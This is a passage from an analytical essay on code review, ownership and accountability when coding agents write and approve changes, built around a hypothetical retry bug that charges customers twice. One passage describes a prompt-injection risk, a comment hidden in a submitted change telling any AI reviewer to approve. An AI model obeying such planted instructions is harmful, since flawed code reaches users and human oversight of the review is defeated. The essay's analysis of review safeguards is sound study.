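Review would fail suddenly if every change took about the same time to understand and Ben divided his time equally among them. But he could instead read six changes a day properly and approve the rest without understanding them. The share he didn't understand would then be 1 − H/G, where H is the six changes he reads properly and G is the day's total. That share would rise gradually, from 25% with eight changes a day to 50% with 12 and 80% with 30.

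If Ben gave every change four minutes, he would have enough time to read some of them. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* advises reviewers to read fewer than 500 lines an hour, or about 33 lines in four minutes. That would cover the median change in the Google study, but the average change in the open-source AI projects would take more than an hour. Even a short change can require more than reading the lines. To notice the missing guard in the retry change, Ben had to think about what happens when the bank's reply gets lost.

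Overload seems to do harm, and most of the evidence fits a gradual decline. In a case study published by AgileConnection, reviewers became less effective as they received more code. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports that researchers have linked longer review queues to more defect-prone changes, and found that reviewers had gone faster through files that later turned out to have defects. There may still be a speed at which approval means almost nothing. CMCrossroads's version of the AgileConnection case study concludes that someone who reviews more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

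If the decline is gradual, a team can benefit from a modest cut in workload. Cutting Ben's load from 30 changes a day to 15 would raise the share he understands from 20% to 40%. If there is a sharp threshold instead, the same cut might achieve nothing.

### Whether tests replace reading

Teams often respond to failures by adding automated tests. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this makes a responsibility vacuum more likely. It takes seconds to see that the tests have passed and much longer to read a diff, so hurried reviewers rely on the tests. Over time, they get used to approving changes without reading them, which further reduces their capacity to review.

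Evidence from before coding agents is mixed. In *The silent helper*, Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik (2020) studied 685 GitHub projects that had adopted a service for automatically testing proposed changes. People discussed pull requests less afterwards, as Romanchuk and Bondar would predict. The drop was about one comment per pull request, according to *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023). But developers didn't revise their pull requests correspondingly less often, so Cassee and colleagues concluded that they were doing the same work with less discussion. For example, a reviewer doesn't need to comment that a change breaks the login page if a test already shows it.

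*Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* (Rahman and Roy, 2018) analysed 578,000 automated builds, in which a computer assembles a program and usually runs its tests. It found that people were more likely to review a change after its build had passed. Projects that ran builds most often had 1.50 review comments per build, compared with 0.84 in those that ran them least. Reviewers may prefer to wait until a change passes before spending time on it, but projects that run more builds may also have more active reviewers.

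Both studies counted comments rather than missed defects, so neither settles the matter. Tests can also do jobs that people do badly, such as checking that hundreds of old features still work. More tests would leave a team worse off only if reviewers cut back on reading that tests can't replace, and this caused more harm than the tests prevented.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that looked more directly at what people do once the tests have passed. The researchers asked 36 programmers to complete short tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a flaw that the automated checks missed. For example, a function that added up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

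Participants fixed the flaw in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Yet they relied on the automated checks alone in only six tasks. In 23 others, they did extra checks that were too general to help much, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. In five, they produced evidence of the flaw but didn't recognise it. Every version of the experiment included automated checks, so it can't show whether passing tests made people check less.

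These participants had no queue of 30 changes and no colleague to rely on, so any failure to understand the code didn't come from overload or from sharing responsibility with another person. They may still have trusted the agent too much. Lack of skill, which more time or a clearer duty wouldn't fix, seems to have been part of the problem. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the flaws and the six beginners fixed 17%, though both groups were small.

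### What practitioners think goes wrong

Agarwal and colleagues have tried to explain why review gets shallower. They sampled 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads about code review and used a language model to label the claims in them. They then built a theory by hand from these claims, with 26 factors and 67 relationships between them.

In the theory, overload makes people skim because they have less time for each change, and the constant work also wears down their motivation. A tired reviewer may therefore read carelessly even when they have enough time for a particular change.

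Reviewers also approve code they don't understand because AI-written code often looks clean and professional, which makes them less suspicious of it. People become more sceptical when they see an agent's output vary from one run to the next, and that scepticism can counteract the effect.

The theory also covers the problem Osmani described, that reviewers have to reconstruct what an agent's code was meant to do. This is slow and tiring, and they may get it wrong however hard they try. An extra ten minutes per change would cut the number Ben can verify from six a day to four. Agents can therefore raise G and lower H at the same time.

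According to the theory, review gets deeper when a team keeps people accountable. One quoted practitioner recommends banning "the AI did it" as an excuse, so that authors know they own the output. This mainly gives Ana a reason to check her agent's work, so it addresses diffusion more than overload.

The theory describes what practitioners believe. Agarwal and colleagues present it as a proposal for others to test and warn that some of the documents may be AI-generated and that vendors and vocal early adopters are overrepresented. A claim that appears in hundreds of posts may also have spread from a few popular ones. Still, the theory is useful for deciding what to measure because it separates causes that would all appear in the data as a quick approval.

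### Which remedies suit which problem

To find out whether Ben is overloaded, a team could give him fewer changes to review. If he reads each one more closely, overload was at least part of the problem. If he has two hours for three changes and still spends four minutes on each, something else is wrong. Rigby and colleagues say that Meta already tracks how long reviewers look at each change, and that one commercial review tool has done so since 2006. A long viewing time doesn't prove that a reviewer was paying attention, but four minutes on a 600-line change suggests that they weren't.

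A team could reduce overload by limiting how many changes its agents submit, giving more people time to review, or letting low-risk changes through without a close reading. Reminding Ben that he is responsible wouldn't give him any more time. If the problem is diffusion of responsibility, the reminder might help, especially if it told him what nobody else would check, but a shorter queue might not.

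Some remedies help with one problem and worsen the other. An AI reviewer can save Ben time but gives him a reason to read less. Greiler wants authors to show reviewers what they understood, chose and verified, with better evidence than a ticked box or a summary written by an agent. This should make Ana check her agent's work and save Ben from guessing the purpose of the change. But if her evidence looks convincing, he may leave more of the checking to her.

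Naming one reviewer for each change makes responsibility clear, but it can leave that reviewer too little time to understand most of the changes. Suppose Ben's team has five reviewers who can each verify six changes a day, enough to cover all 30. If authors always name Ben because he knows payments best, he gets four minutes per change while his colleagues have nothing to review.

Review work already tends to be uneven. Rigby and colleagues cite research by Hajari and others on open-source projects, in which the busiest 20% of reviewers did 80% of the reviews. Developers at Mozilla told Kucera and colleagues that without group requests, reviews would go to the same few knowledgeable people. That would overload them and stop newer colleagues from learning the code, leaving fewer people able to review it later.

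Meta's trial of named reviewers partly avoided this problem by choosing among several suitable people, but it took place in 2023, when agents weren't yet submitting changes in large numbers. In Meta's trial of favouring less busy reviewers, the workload of those at the top of the software's list fell by 18%, far less than the 73% predicted by a test on past data, because authors often chose someone else. So a team that names reviewers probably also needs a firm limit on how many changes each person can receive, even if some changes have to wait.

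## Review and approval by agents

When agents write more changes than people can read, a team can limit the agents or stop requiring human review. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues for the second. An agent that didn't write the change would review it, and a person would step in only if that agent was unsure or the change was risky.

If nobody expects Ben to check the retry change, he has no checking to leave to others. Ana would be the only person with a duty to make sure the change was safe, which might make her more careful. But she could still rely on the reviewing agent, in which case no person would have checked it.

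### The case against mandatory human review

Monperrus's argument has three premises:

- Agents can meet every goal of code review faster and more cheaply than people.
- Having agents write code while still requiring people to review it is a dead end.
- For most changes, human review now costs more than it is worth.

Even if agents review as well as people, a team might want both, because each may catch flaws the other misses. Monperrus replies that as agents improve, fewer flaws remain for a person to find, while the person's time costs the same. The paper contains no new data, so the argument depends on other researchers' findings.

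### How well agents review code

Monperrus points to SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix problems that users reported in real Python projects. Early systems solved under 2% of the tasks, and the best agents now solve more than 80%. But the agents are told what the problem is, whereas a reviewer has to notice problems that nobody has reported. Monperrus's main evidence on code review comes from 2022 and 2023, before current agents existed.

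*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) used the AIDev data to compare changes that only automated reviewers had commented on with changes that only people had commented on. Projects merged 45% of the 281 changes in the first group and 68% of the 1,176 in the second. They closed 35% of the first group and 22% of the second without merging.

A low merge rate among changes reviewed only by AI is weak evidence that agents review badly, because a good reviewer sometimes stops a bad change. These changes probably also differed from the start from those that people reviewed. An AI reviewer can comment on every change automatically, while people tend to comment on changes they might want. A change that interests nobody will therefore get only an AI review and probably never merge, however good that review was.

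Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that irrelevant comments were part of the problem. They searched the automated comments on 98 rejected changes for words related to errors, security, design and similar concerns. In 60% of the changes, less than about a third of the comments contained such words. But they didn't do the same for merged changes, so we can't tell whether irrelevant comments led to rejection. GitHub's security scanner, which isn't a general AI reviewer, had reviewed 36 of the 98 changes, more than any other tool. All of these data come from 2025, so they are weak evidence about current agents.

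Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, tested reviewing more directly. They took 234 comments that people had made on real pull requests and turned each into an automated test that failed on the original code and passed once the problem was fixed. Then they gave the pull requests to four AI reviewers and had a coding agent revise the code using each reviewer's comments. If the revised code passed the test, the AI reviewer had probably noticed the same problem as the person.

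Claude Code did best, with 32% of the tests passed, and OpenAI's Codex passed 20%. All four reviewers together passed 41.5%.

People score 100% on this benchmark by design, because it contains only problems that a person found, so these results don't mean that people are three times as good at reviewing. The benchmark also penalises a reviewer that finds the right problem but suggests a different fix. In one case, a person and Claude Code both noticed that a database field was too short for some values. The person wanted a field without a limit, but Claude Code suggested a longer limit and so failed the test.

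The AI reviewers also raised many issues that the human reviewers hadn't mentioned. Zhang and colleagues checked 92 of the AI comments by hand and judged 84% useful. The AI reviewers paid more attention than people did to unusual inputs and missing tests, and less to design, documentation and how easy the code would be to maintain. They often lacked knowledge of the project. For example, one human reviewer asked for a check to match how the rest of the project did it, which is hard to infer from the diff alone.

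This counts against the claim that agents already meet every goal of review, at least as of early 2026. But Anthropic's test on past claude.ai bugs showed that agents find some flaws that people miss. In a later project on 123 open-source libraries, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

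Vendors' figures are harder to interpret. Chowdhury and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Qodo, which sells AI review, in which 80% of pull requests received no human comments when AI review was on. Reviewers may have had nothing to add to the tool's review, or they may have stopped checking the changes.

Spreading knowledge through a team may be the part of review that agents do worst. Monperrus notes that they can write an explanation of every change when it merges, which most busy colleagues don't do. But an explanation only spreads knowledge if somebody reads it, and people who aren't reviewing the change may have no reason to. Monperrus accepts that teams could lose informal conversations about the code and suggests replacing them with pair programming and mentoring.

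### Whether human review of agents' code can last

People who review agents' code provide some assurance, though less than anyone relying on them would want. Programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed about two fifths of the flaws that the tests had missed. Monperrus therefore overstates the problem when he argues that reviewers provide no real assurance because they approve whatever looks right and passes the tests.

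The argument that people can't keep up with reviews is stronger, because each engineer now merges much more code. If it were decisive, though, we might expect projects to be giving up on human review, and Agarwal and colleagues found human review becoming more common in open-source projects. However, many of those reviews came only from the person who invoked the agent, and the trend could change as the volume of code grows.

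Developers don't expect to stop reviewing code. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies, including SAP and Ericsson. Of these, 47% expected to spend more time on review in five years and 23% expected to spend less. Some had doubts about AI both writing and reviewing code. One said that "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it".

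Monperrus acknowledges that an agent may miss the same problems as the agent that wrote the code, and suggests requiring several agents, perhaps built on different models, to agree. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much this would help. The four AI reviewers passed 41.5% of the tests between them. We would expect about 69% if they had missed problems independently, so they tended to miss the same ones. Some of this overlap may come from tests that required one particular fix, but it suggests that adding a second or third agent helps less than its own score would suggest.

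Agreement between agents also offers limited protection against deliberate attacks. Someone who submits a change can hide instructions in it, such as a comment telling any AI reviewer to approve. Monperrus says nobody has fully solved this problem. Several agents that read the same text might all follow the hidden instruction.

Instead of ending mandatory review, a team could use agents to make human review faster. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents help describe each change, choose reviewers and look for flaws, while people keep the important decisions. This is also a proposal rather than a tested system, and it would still give Ben an AI review to lean on.

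### What human review costs

Monperrus estimates that developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review. Developers surveyed by Dorner and colleagues reported a median of about three hours a week, or 7.5% of a 40-hour week. Both are large shares of working time, and whether they are justified depends on what the reviews prevent.

Suppose an engineer's 20-minute review of a change costs $30. After an agent has reviewed the changes, 1% still have a serious flaw, and a person would catch 40% of those flaws. Catching one flaw would then take 250 human reviews on average and cost $7,500. That would be too much for an internal website where a typical flaw takes an hour to fix, but worth paying for a service that might charge thousands of customers twice. If better agents cut the share of flawed changes to 0.1%, each catch would cost $75,000, and human review would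 make sense for far fewer changes.

Monperrus is probably right about many routine changes, and increasingly so. But the paper doesn't estimate how much harm the remaining flaws do, so it doesn't show that human review is no longer worthwhile for most changes. Monperrus would also keep human reviewers for high-risk changes, unfamiliar design choices, and regulated code where a named person must be legally accountable. The disagreement is therefore mainly about who decides which changes are risky. The retry change looked routine, and an agent that didn't notice the missing guard might not notice that the change was dangerous either.

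### Proof instead of reading

Tests and code review cover only some of the inputs a program could receive, but a mathematical proof can cover all of them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it. It doesn't matter if the AI writes nonsense along the way, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any proof with an invalid step.

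Proofs used to take too much work to be practical for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in proofs about software, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs.

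A sound proof checker can verify Claude's 180 million lines of proof, which are too many for anyone to read, but a person still needs to read the statement of what Claude proved. *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 places where a test passes data to a library. For inputs under 64 MB, they guarantee that the program finishes without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own internal checks. The proofs assume that the processor and operating system behave as described in a mathematical model.

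The retry change could have passed a proof like this, because charging a customer twice doesn't require a crash. The team would need to prove something about payments, for example that for every payment *p*, however many replies get lost,

charges(*p*) ≤ 1

A service that never charges anyone also satisfies this condition, so the team would need a second one, such as that every valid payment eventually goes through if the bank keeps responding. The proof would also need a model of the bank. If the model has the bank keeping each payment's label forever, but the real bank deletes it after a day, a late retry could still charge someone twice.

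Once somebody had written these conditions, every later change would have to satisfy them. Ana's agent couldn't have produced a valid proof for its retry code, so Ben would not have had to spot the missing guard. This is a big improvement on review, where somebody has to think of double charging each time, but somebody still has to think of it once. Similarly, Seemann (2026) says in *Releasing AI-generated software* that the most common mistake with tests is to leave one out, and that the team may not realise it is missing.

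Somebody therefore has to be responsible for choosing what to prove. If an agent also writes the conditions and no one reads them, the team has a guarantee but doesn't know what it covers. Responsibility could diffuse here too, since Ana might assume that whoever set up the proofs had dealt with double charging, while that person might assume that reviewers would handle anything specific to payments. Still, a page of conditions takes far less time to read than a constant stream of diffs, so one person could realistically be responsible for it.

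### What an approval records

If the company later wants to know whether anyone checked the retry change, it will probably start with the approval. Farrag and Saber studied how much such records can show. They collected 121 documents, including documentation for the four coding tools and 18 policy documents from seven providers. They then divided the work into nine events: assigning a task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening the pull request, running checks, review, approval, merging and deployment.

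For each event, they asked who may act, who acted, who must check the work, who bears the consequences and what record remains. They found that questions about checking had failed to separate whether a tool stops the work until a check happens from whether a person does the checking.

| | A person checks | A machine checks |
|---|---|---|
| The work can't proceed without the check | Required approval by a colleague | Required automated tests; Cursor's agent, which approves changes below a risk threshold |
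| The work can proceed anyway | Advice to review before merging | Comments from an AI reviewer |

Of the 18 mechanisms classified, 15 stop the work until a check happens. But teams can turn 13 of those 15 on or off, or may be able to bypass them. So we can't tell from the tool a team uses whether anyone has to check the changes.

A compulsory approval step may involve very little review. By default, GitHub won't run certain automated jobs on a change from its own agent, Copilot, until a person clicks a button. GitHub tells the person to inspect the change first, but the jobs run even if the person clicks without reading it. Waiting for the click also slows testing, and in March 2026 GitHub let teams remove this step (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

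Farrag and Saber found no record that a user had done the checks that the terms of service require. GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review and keeps that entry for 180 days. It doesn't show whether the review was an approval or only a comment, or what the reviewer examined.

There are records besides the audit log. The AIDev data, which researchers collected from GitHub, distinguish approvals from comments and requests for changes. So a company could probably still establish that Ben approved the retry change, but the approval wouldn't show whether he had thought about lost replies.

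The finding also concerns the tools' documentation, not everything the tools do. Farrag and Saber originally claimed that eight things were undocumented, but later readers found five of them in the documentation. They read the relevant pages in full to confirm that no record of checking is documented, but this could still be wrong. They also present no case in which a missing record caused harm.

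An agent could in principle leave a better record than Ben by logging which files it opened, which tests it ran and why it considered the change safe. But an agent's approval can look much like a person's. GitHub's audit log can mark an action as an agent's, but a Cursor automation with shared team ownership acts through a shared service account. Farrag and Saber found no documentation that GitHub would mark that account as an agent.

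### What vendors promise and what their products do

Cursor's terms, updated in August 2026, make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, while Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* describes a product that approves changes according to a team's criteria. The two aren't strictly inconsistent, because a person can delegate a task and still be responsible for the result. But the terms don't specifically cover an agent that approves changes, so customers have to work out what their duty to evaluate means when Cursor's own product does the evaluating.

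GitHub seems stricter at first, because its coding agent can't approve or merge its own pull requests. If a team requires approvals, the person who assigned the task can't provide one either, so Ana would need a colleague to approve the change. GitHub says it does this to preserve the controls that required approvals are supposed to provide.

GitHub has since given its AI reviewer more authority. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on 1 September that Copilot can give approvals that count towards the number a team requires. This is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. Like a person's approval, Copilot's lapses if someone adds code afterwards.

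A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had announced that the same reviewer could automatically review pull requests from bots, including GitHub's own coding agent. GitHub didn't say whether the reviewer's approval can count on those pull requests. If it can, one Copilot product could write a change and another could approve it. Neither would be approving its own work, but they might miss the same problems, and the main reason for a second reviewer is to catch what the author missed.

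Even when the approval option is off, every Copilot review now includes an opinion on whether the change is ready to approve. Ben would see that opinion before deciding whether to approve the change himself. An explicit "ready" might reassure him more than a lack of comments did.

AI providers' terms of service don't help much in dividing responsibility within a team. Treude (2026) found in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* that some providers make users responsible for the output and also limit their own liability. Anthropic's consumer terms, for example, cap its total liability at the greater of $100 and the amount the customer paid. OpenAI tells users to check output for accuracy, "including using human review as appropriate", but leaves them to decide when human review is appropriate.

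Treude argues that this arrangement made sense when a person supervised every suggestion, but fits less well as agents carry out long tasks on their own. Developers may also never see the terms after creating an account. If Ana's employer signed the contract, she and Ben may not know that the employer promised to check the agent's output.

The duty to check also varies between contracts. Farrag and Saber found that GitHub's terms for individual users explicitly require them to review, test and validate AI output. They found no such requirement in three documents that cover GitHub's large business customers. (A company may still have that duty under general law.)

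None of the 18 policy documents searched refers to any of the nine events in the engineering sense. The contracts assign responsibility for "output" as a whole and don't distinguish the person who requested a change from the person who approved it. Even if the contract clearly makes the company responsible, Ana and Ben can each assume that the other is checking.

### The retry change with an agent in Ben's place

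Suppose Ana's team lets an agent approve low-risk changes. As before, her agent leaves out the guard against double charging, and the AI reviewer reports no problems. The approving agent now has to rate the change's risk. Under the template that accompanies Cursor's *Assess PR risk and assign reviewers*, an agent may approve low-risk or very low-risk changes but never high-risk ones.

If the agent judges the retry change by its short diff and passing tests, it may well rate the change as low risk. Cursor's product can withhold approval when an AI reviewer reports a problem that needs a person's attention, but there is no such report here. The change merges and customers pay twice, as they did when Ben approved it, and the main difference is that Ben spends no time on the review.

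A team could prevent this by requiring a person to approve any change to the payment service. Vendors recommend similar limits. The AI review vendor cubic suggests allowing automatic approval much sooner for documentation than for payments, and Greptile's *Auto-approve PRs* recommends it only for low-risk changes. Cursor's template also bars the agent from approving anything that requires a code owner's review.

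Under such a rule, the retry change would go to Ben after all, and he might review it better than he did originally. He would have fewer changes to review, and he would get each one because the team had decided that an agent's judgement wasn't enough. He could still be reassured when the AI reviewer raised no concerns, but he would have less reason to treat his own check as a formality.

cubic also has a "shadow" mode, in which its agent shows which changes it would have approved but leaves the decision to people. This lets a team test the agent first, although rare failures are hard to detect this way. If one in 500 of the changes it would approve causes a serious failure, there is about a 67% chance that a trial with 200 such changes will include none of them. The team could easily conclude that the agent was safe for payments when it wasn't.

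Teams can also have people check the plan instead of the code. The developer kurtextrem describes a team whose agent approves a low-risk change only after someone other than the author has agreed to the general approach in Slack. The team found this faster than code review. It might have worked for the retry change, because a colleague who knows payments could have asked, without reading any code, what happens when the bank's reply gets lost. But a thumbs-up emoji is enough to give consent, so people could start approving plans out of habit too.

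If the agent approves the change, Ben has nothing to explain at the meeting after the failure. The person who set the risk threshold does, but they may have set it months earlier and never have seen this change. They had the authority to let the agent approve it, but how well they can answer for the result depends on how well they understood which changes would fall below the threshold. If the team never made anyone responsible for the threshold, Ana is the only person who had a clear reason to check this change, and she had seen an approval too.

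## Who owns code written by agents

When engineers say that somebody "owns" a piece of code, they can mean at least four things: that the owner wrote most of it, appears in the project's list of code owners, understands it, or has to maintain it. The same person or team usually fits all four descriptions when people write the code by hand, but when an agent writes it, the descriptions can easily fit different parties, as they did with the retry change.

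| | If Ana had written the code by hand | With Ana's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the lines | Ana | The agent |
| Appears in the list of code owners | Ana's team | Ana's team |
| Understands the code | Ana, and Ben if he read it closely | Ana or Ben if either read it closely, otherwise nobody |
| Has to maintain it | Ana's team, which can ask Ana how it works | Ana's team, which may have nobody to ask |

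### Authorship and defects

The best-known research on code ownership measures it by who wrote the code. In *Don't Touch My Code!*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2011) studied the components of Windows Vista and Windows 7. They counted each component's minor contributors, who had each made less than 5% of its changes, and measured its top contributor's share of the changes. Components with many minor contributors or no dominant author tended to have more faults before release and more failures afterwards. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) note in *Who Finishes the Job?* that the number of minor contributors tracked failures more closely than a component's size or complexity did.

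The pattern seems weaker in some other projects. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) found it in Vista, Eclipse and Firefox, but its strength varied. *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software* (Foucault, Falleri and Blanc) repeated the analysis on seven open-source projects, and its results led others to doubt that ownership matters for quality in general. A 2015 follow-up by Foucault and others confirmed the correlation but found that ownership added little to what other measures predicted.

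*Code Ownership and Software Quality* (Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka, 2015) then looked at individual files in Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows. Files in which nobody had made more than half of the changes had, on average, six times as many bugs as files with a main author. That comparison doesn't adjust for how often people edited each file, and frequently edited files will have more contributors and more bugs. Still, ownership predicted which files had bugs much better than the number of edits did, so frequent editing can't fully explain the difference. The predictions based on ownership caught a median of only 38% of the files with bugs, so other factors must also matter.

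These studies treat someone who reviews a component every week but rarely writes code for it as an outsider. Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality*, corrected for this by giving each person two scores for each module:

authorship share = changes the person wrote ÷ all changes

review share = sum of the person's shares of each review ÷ all changes

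In one version, everyone who reviews a change gets an equal share of the credit for reviewing it. Suppose the payment service has had 100 changes. Ben wrote three of them and reviewed 40, 20 alone and 20 with one colleague. His authorship share is 3%, which makes him a minor contributor, but his review share is (20 + 20 × ½) ÷ 100, or 30%.

In six releases of the open-source systems Qt and OpenStack, between 13% and 58% of minor authors were major contributors once reviewing was counted. Modules were more likely to have defects after release when more of their contributors had done little of either the writing or the reviewing, even after the researchers adjusted for size and the amount of change. Minor authors who reviewed a lot were more common in modules without defects. These are correlations, but they suggest that familiarity with the code matters more than having written it.

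### When an agent wrote the lines

An agent can make a developer's authorship share too high or too low. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that Codex's work appears under the developer's login and that fewer than 2% of its commits carry any marker of the agent's involvement. Ana could therefore be recorded as the payment service's main author without having read its code. If the agent used its own account instead, everyone on the team could be recorded as a minor contributor, including people who had checked every line.

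An agent that wrote most of a component may also not protect it as a human author would. Greiler and colleagues assume that main authors protect their components, for example by reviewing other people's changes and writing tests. An agent normally does these things only when someone tells it to, and it may start each task with no memory of the last one beyond the notes in the project. But it can read the whole component before every change, which few human outsiders would do, so having many minor contributors may do less harm when they are agents. The Windows data can't show whether either possibility is true, because people wrote all of that code.

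The person who invokes the agent may not safeguard the code either. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research by Seo and others in which developers felt less ownership of code as the AI worked more independently.

Agents don't seem to have greatly changed who contributes. Gao and colleagues found that people who had written none of a project's existing code opened 67.5% of AI-assisted pull requests and 61.0% of the rest. Review differed more, and their AI-assisted pull requests received the least.

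A team that keeps a list of code owners does not need to count lines to decide who is responsible. The list also routes changes to those owners for review. But it stays the same when agents rewrite a component, so an engineer can remain the official owner of code that no longer resembles anything they have read.

### Comprehension debt

Comprehension debt is the growing amount of code in use that nobody on the team understands. Osmani (2026), in *Comprehension Debt*, contrasts it with technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts in the code create later. Technical debt tends to show up as slow builds and tangled dependencies, whereas code that nobody understands can look clean and pass every test. Osmani describes a student team, first reported by the researcher Margaret-Anne Storey, that by week seven could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. Nobody on the team could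 explain why they had designed the system that way.

Ahmad's *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026), which draws on 621 diary entries by students, measures comprehension debt against what a team needs to understand to maintain its code, so a script that nobody understands adds almost none if the team will delete it next week. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) points out that a team can use AI heavily and have little debt if people check and explain the results, while one critical component that nobody understands can create a lot. The share of code that AI wrote is therefore a poor measure of comprehension debt.

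Diffusion of responsibility could add to the debt of code that teams have yet to understand, but teams also take on this debt knowingly. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), developers described accepting code because it ran and putting off understanding it so they wouldn't slow down.

### How much people learn when AI writes the code

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

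The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on debugging questions. Participants without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Shen and Tamkin think the participants without AI learned how the library worked by solving those errors. The AI group wasn't significantly faster.

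The average hides large differences in how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six styles.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
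| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The first and last rows are the most relevant to ownership. Both groups let the AI write the code, but those who then asked about it scored more than twice as high and took less than five minutes longer. This is only weak evidence, because one group had four people and the other had two. Participants also chose how to use the AI, so those who asked good questions may already have been better programmers.

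The overall result may not hold for other kinds of work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a 211-person trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI. The gains were concentrated among people who had used it to explain concepts.

Shen and Tamkin measured how well people learned a library, which isn't quite the same as how well they understood the code they submitted. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested that understanding with 35 students, academics and developers. Each participant wrote one short piece of code by hand and produced another with a chat assistant, then looked for errors the researchers had planted in both. On average, participants finished 20% faster and found 11% more of the errors in the code they had written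 themselves.

People who had generated code by chat still understood much of it, but their tasks involved a single function, and they had to write prompts and fit the output into a program. An agent can do the whole job after one request. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and others in which 54 students built a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. Those with the agent did substantially worse on questions about their own code.

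Forgetting how code works may matter less than it used to, because an agent can read the code and explain it within minutes. A current agent would quite likely have told Ana that her retry code could charge a customer twice, but only if she had thought to ask. Practitioners in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) saw AI as both a cause of cognitive debt and a way to reduce it, but one warned that a plausible explanation doesn't necessarily leave people with a lasting understanding.

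### Who fixes agents' changes

Some teams have stopped trying to learn the code they don't understand. When it breaks, they give the bug to an agent and rerun the tests. That could work well if agents reliably fix their own mistakes.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for such repairs in AIDev projects with at least 500 stars. They searched for later pull requests that fixed a bug, edited at least one of the same files and merged within 30 days of the original change. They then used a language model to check whether each one repaired the original change. A person rechecked a sample and found that 90% of the repairs the model had identified were genuine.

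In the first half of 2025, 3.68% of agents' merged changes needed a confirmed fix, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The difference is probably real, but it could be small, and the comparison doesn't adjust for the type or size of each change. It also leaves out flaws that nobody noticed within a month. Today's agents may do better.

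It was hard to predict which changes would need fixing. The best clue was how much work a change had taken before it merged. Within a project, an agent's change with ten times as many commits as another had about six times the odds of needing a fix.

The agent that made the original change also made 69.6% of the fixes. People made 27.4%, and other agents made the rest. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues conclude that agents mostly finish their own work.

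I think this reads too much into the figure. "The same agent" means the same product, so a team that uses Codex for most of its work will normally use it for the fix too. Someone probably still noticed the problem and asked for the repair, but the study doesn't identify that person. It may have been the original invoker, who was then maintaining the change, or a colleague who had never seen the code, in which case the work had passed to someone else even though the record shows Codex both times.

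Sawada and others found something very different when they tracked 508 files that agents had created: people made 83.2% of all the commits. This figure covers every kind of commit, not only fixes, which may explain much of the difference. Agents could also have made some of the commits attributed to people, using a person's login.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research by Rigby and others showing that when a developer leaves a team, experienced insiders adopt the abandoned code. They can do this because they learned about the code while its author was still there. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues worry that an agent leaves no such insider behind, and they ask what will happen when a vendor retires the model that wrote the code. Retiring the model may change little in itself, since a newer one can read the code just as well. An insider is harder to replace, because people become insiders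 only by working on the code or reviewing it closely.

### Open-source rules on who answers for a change

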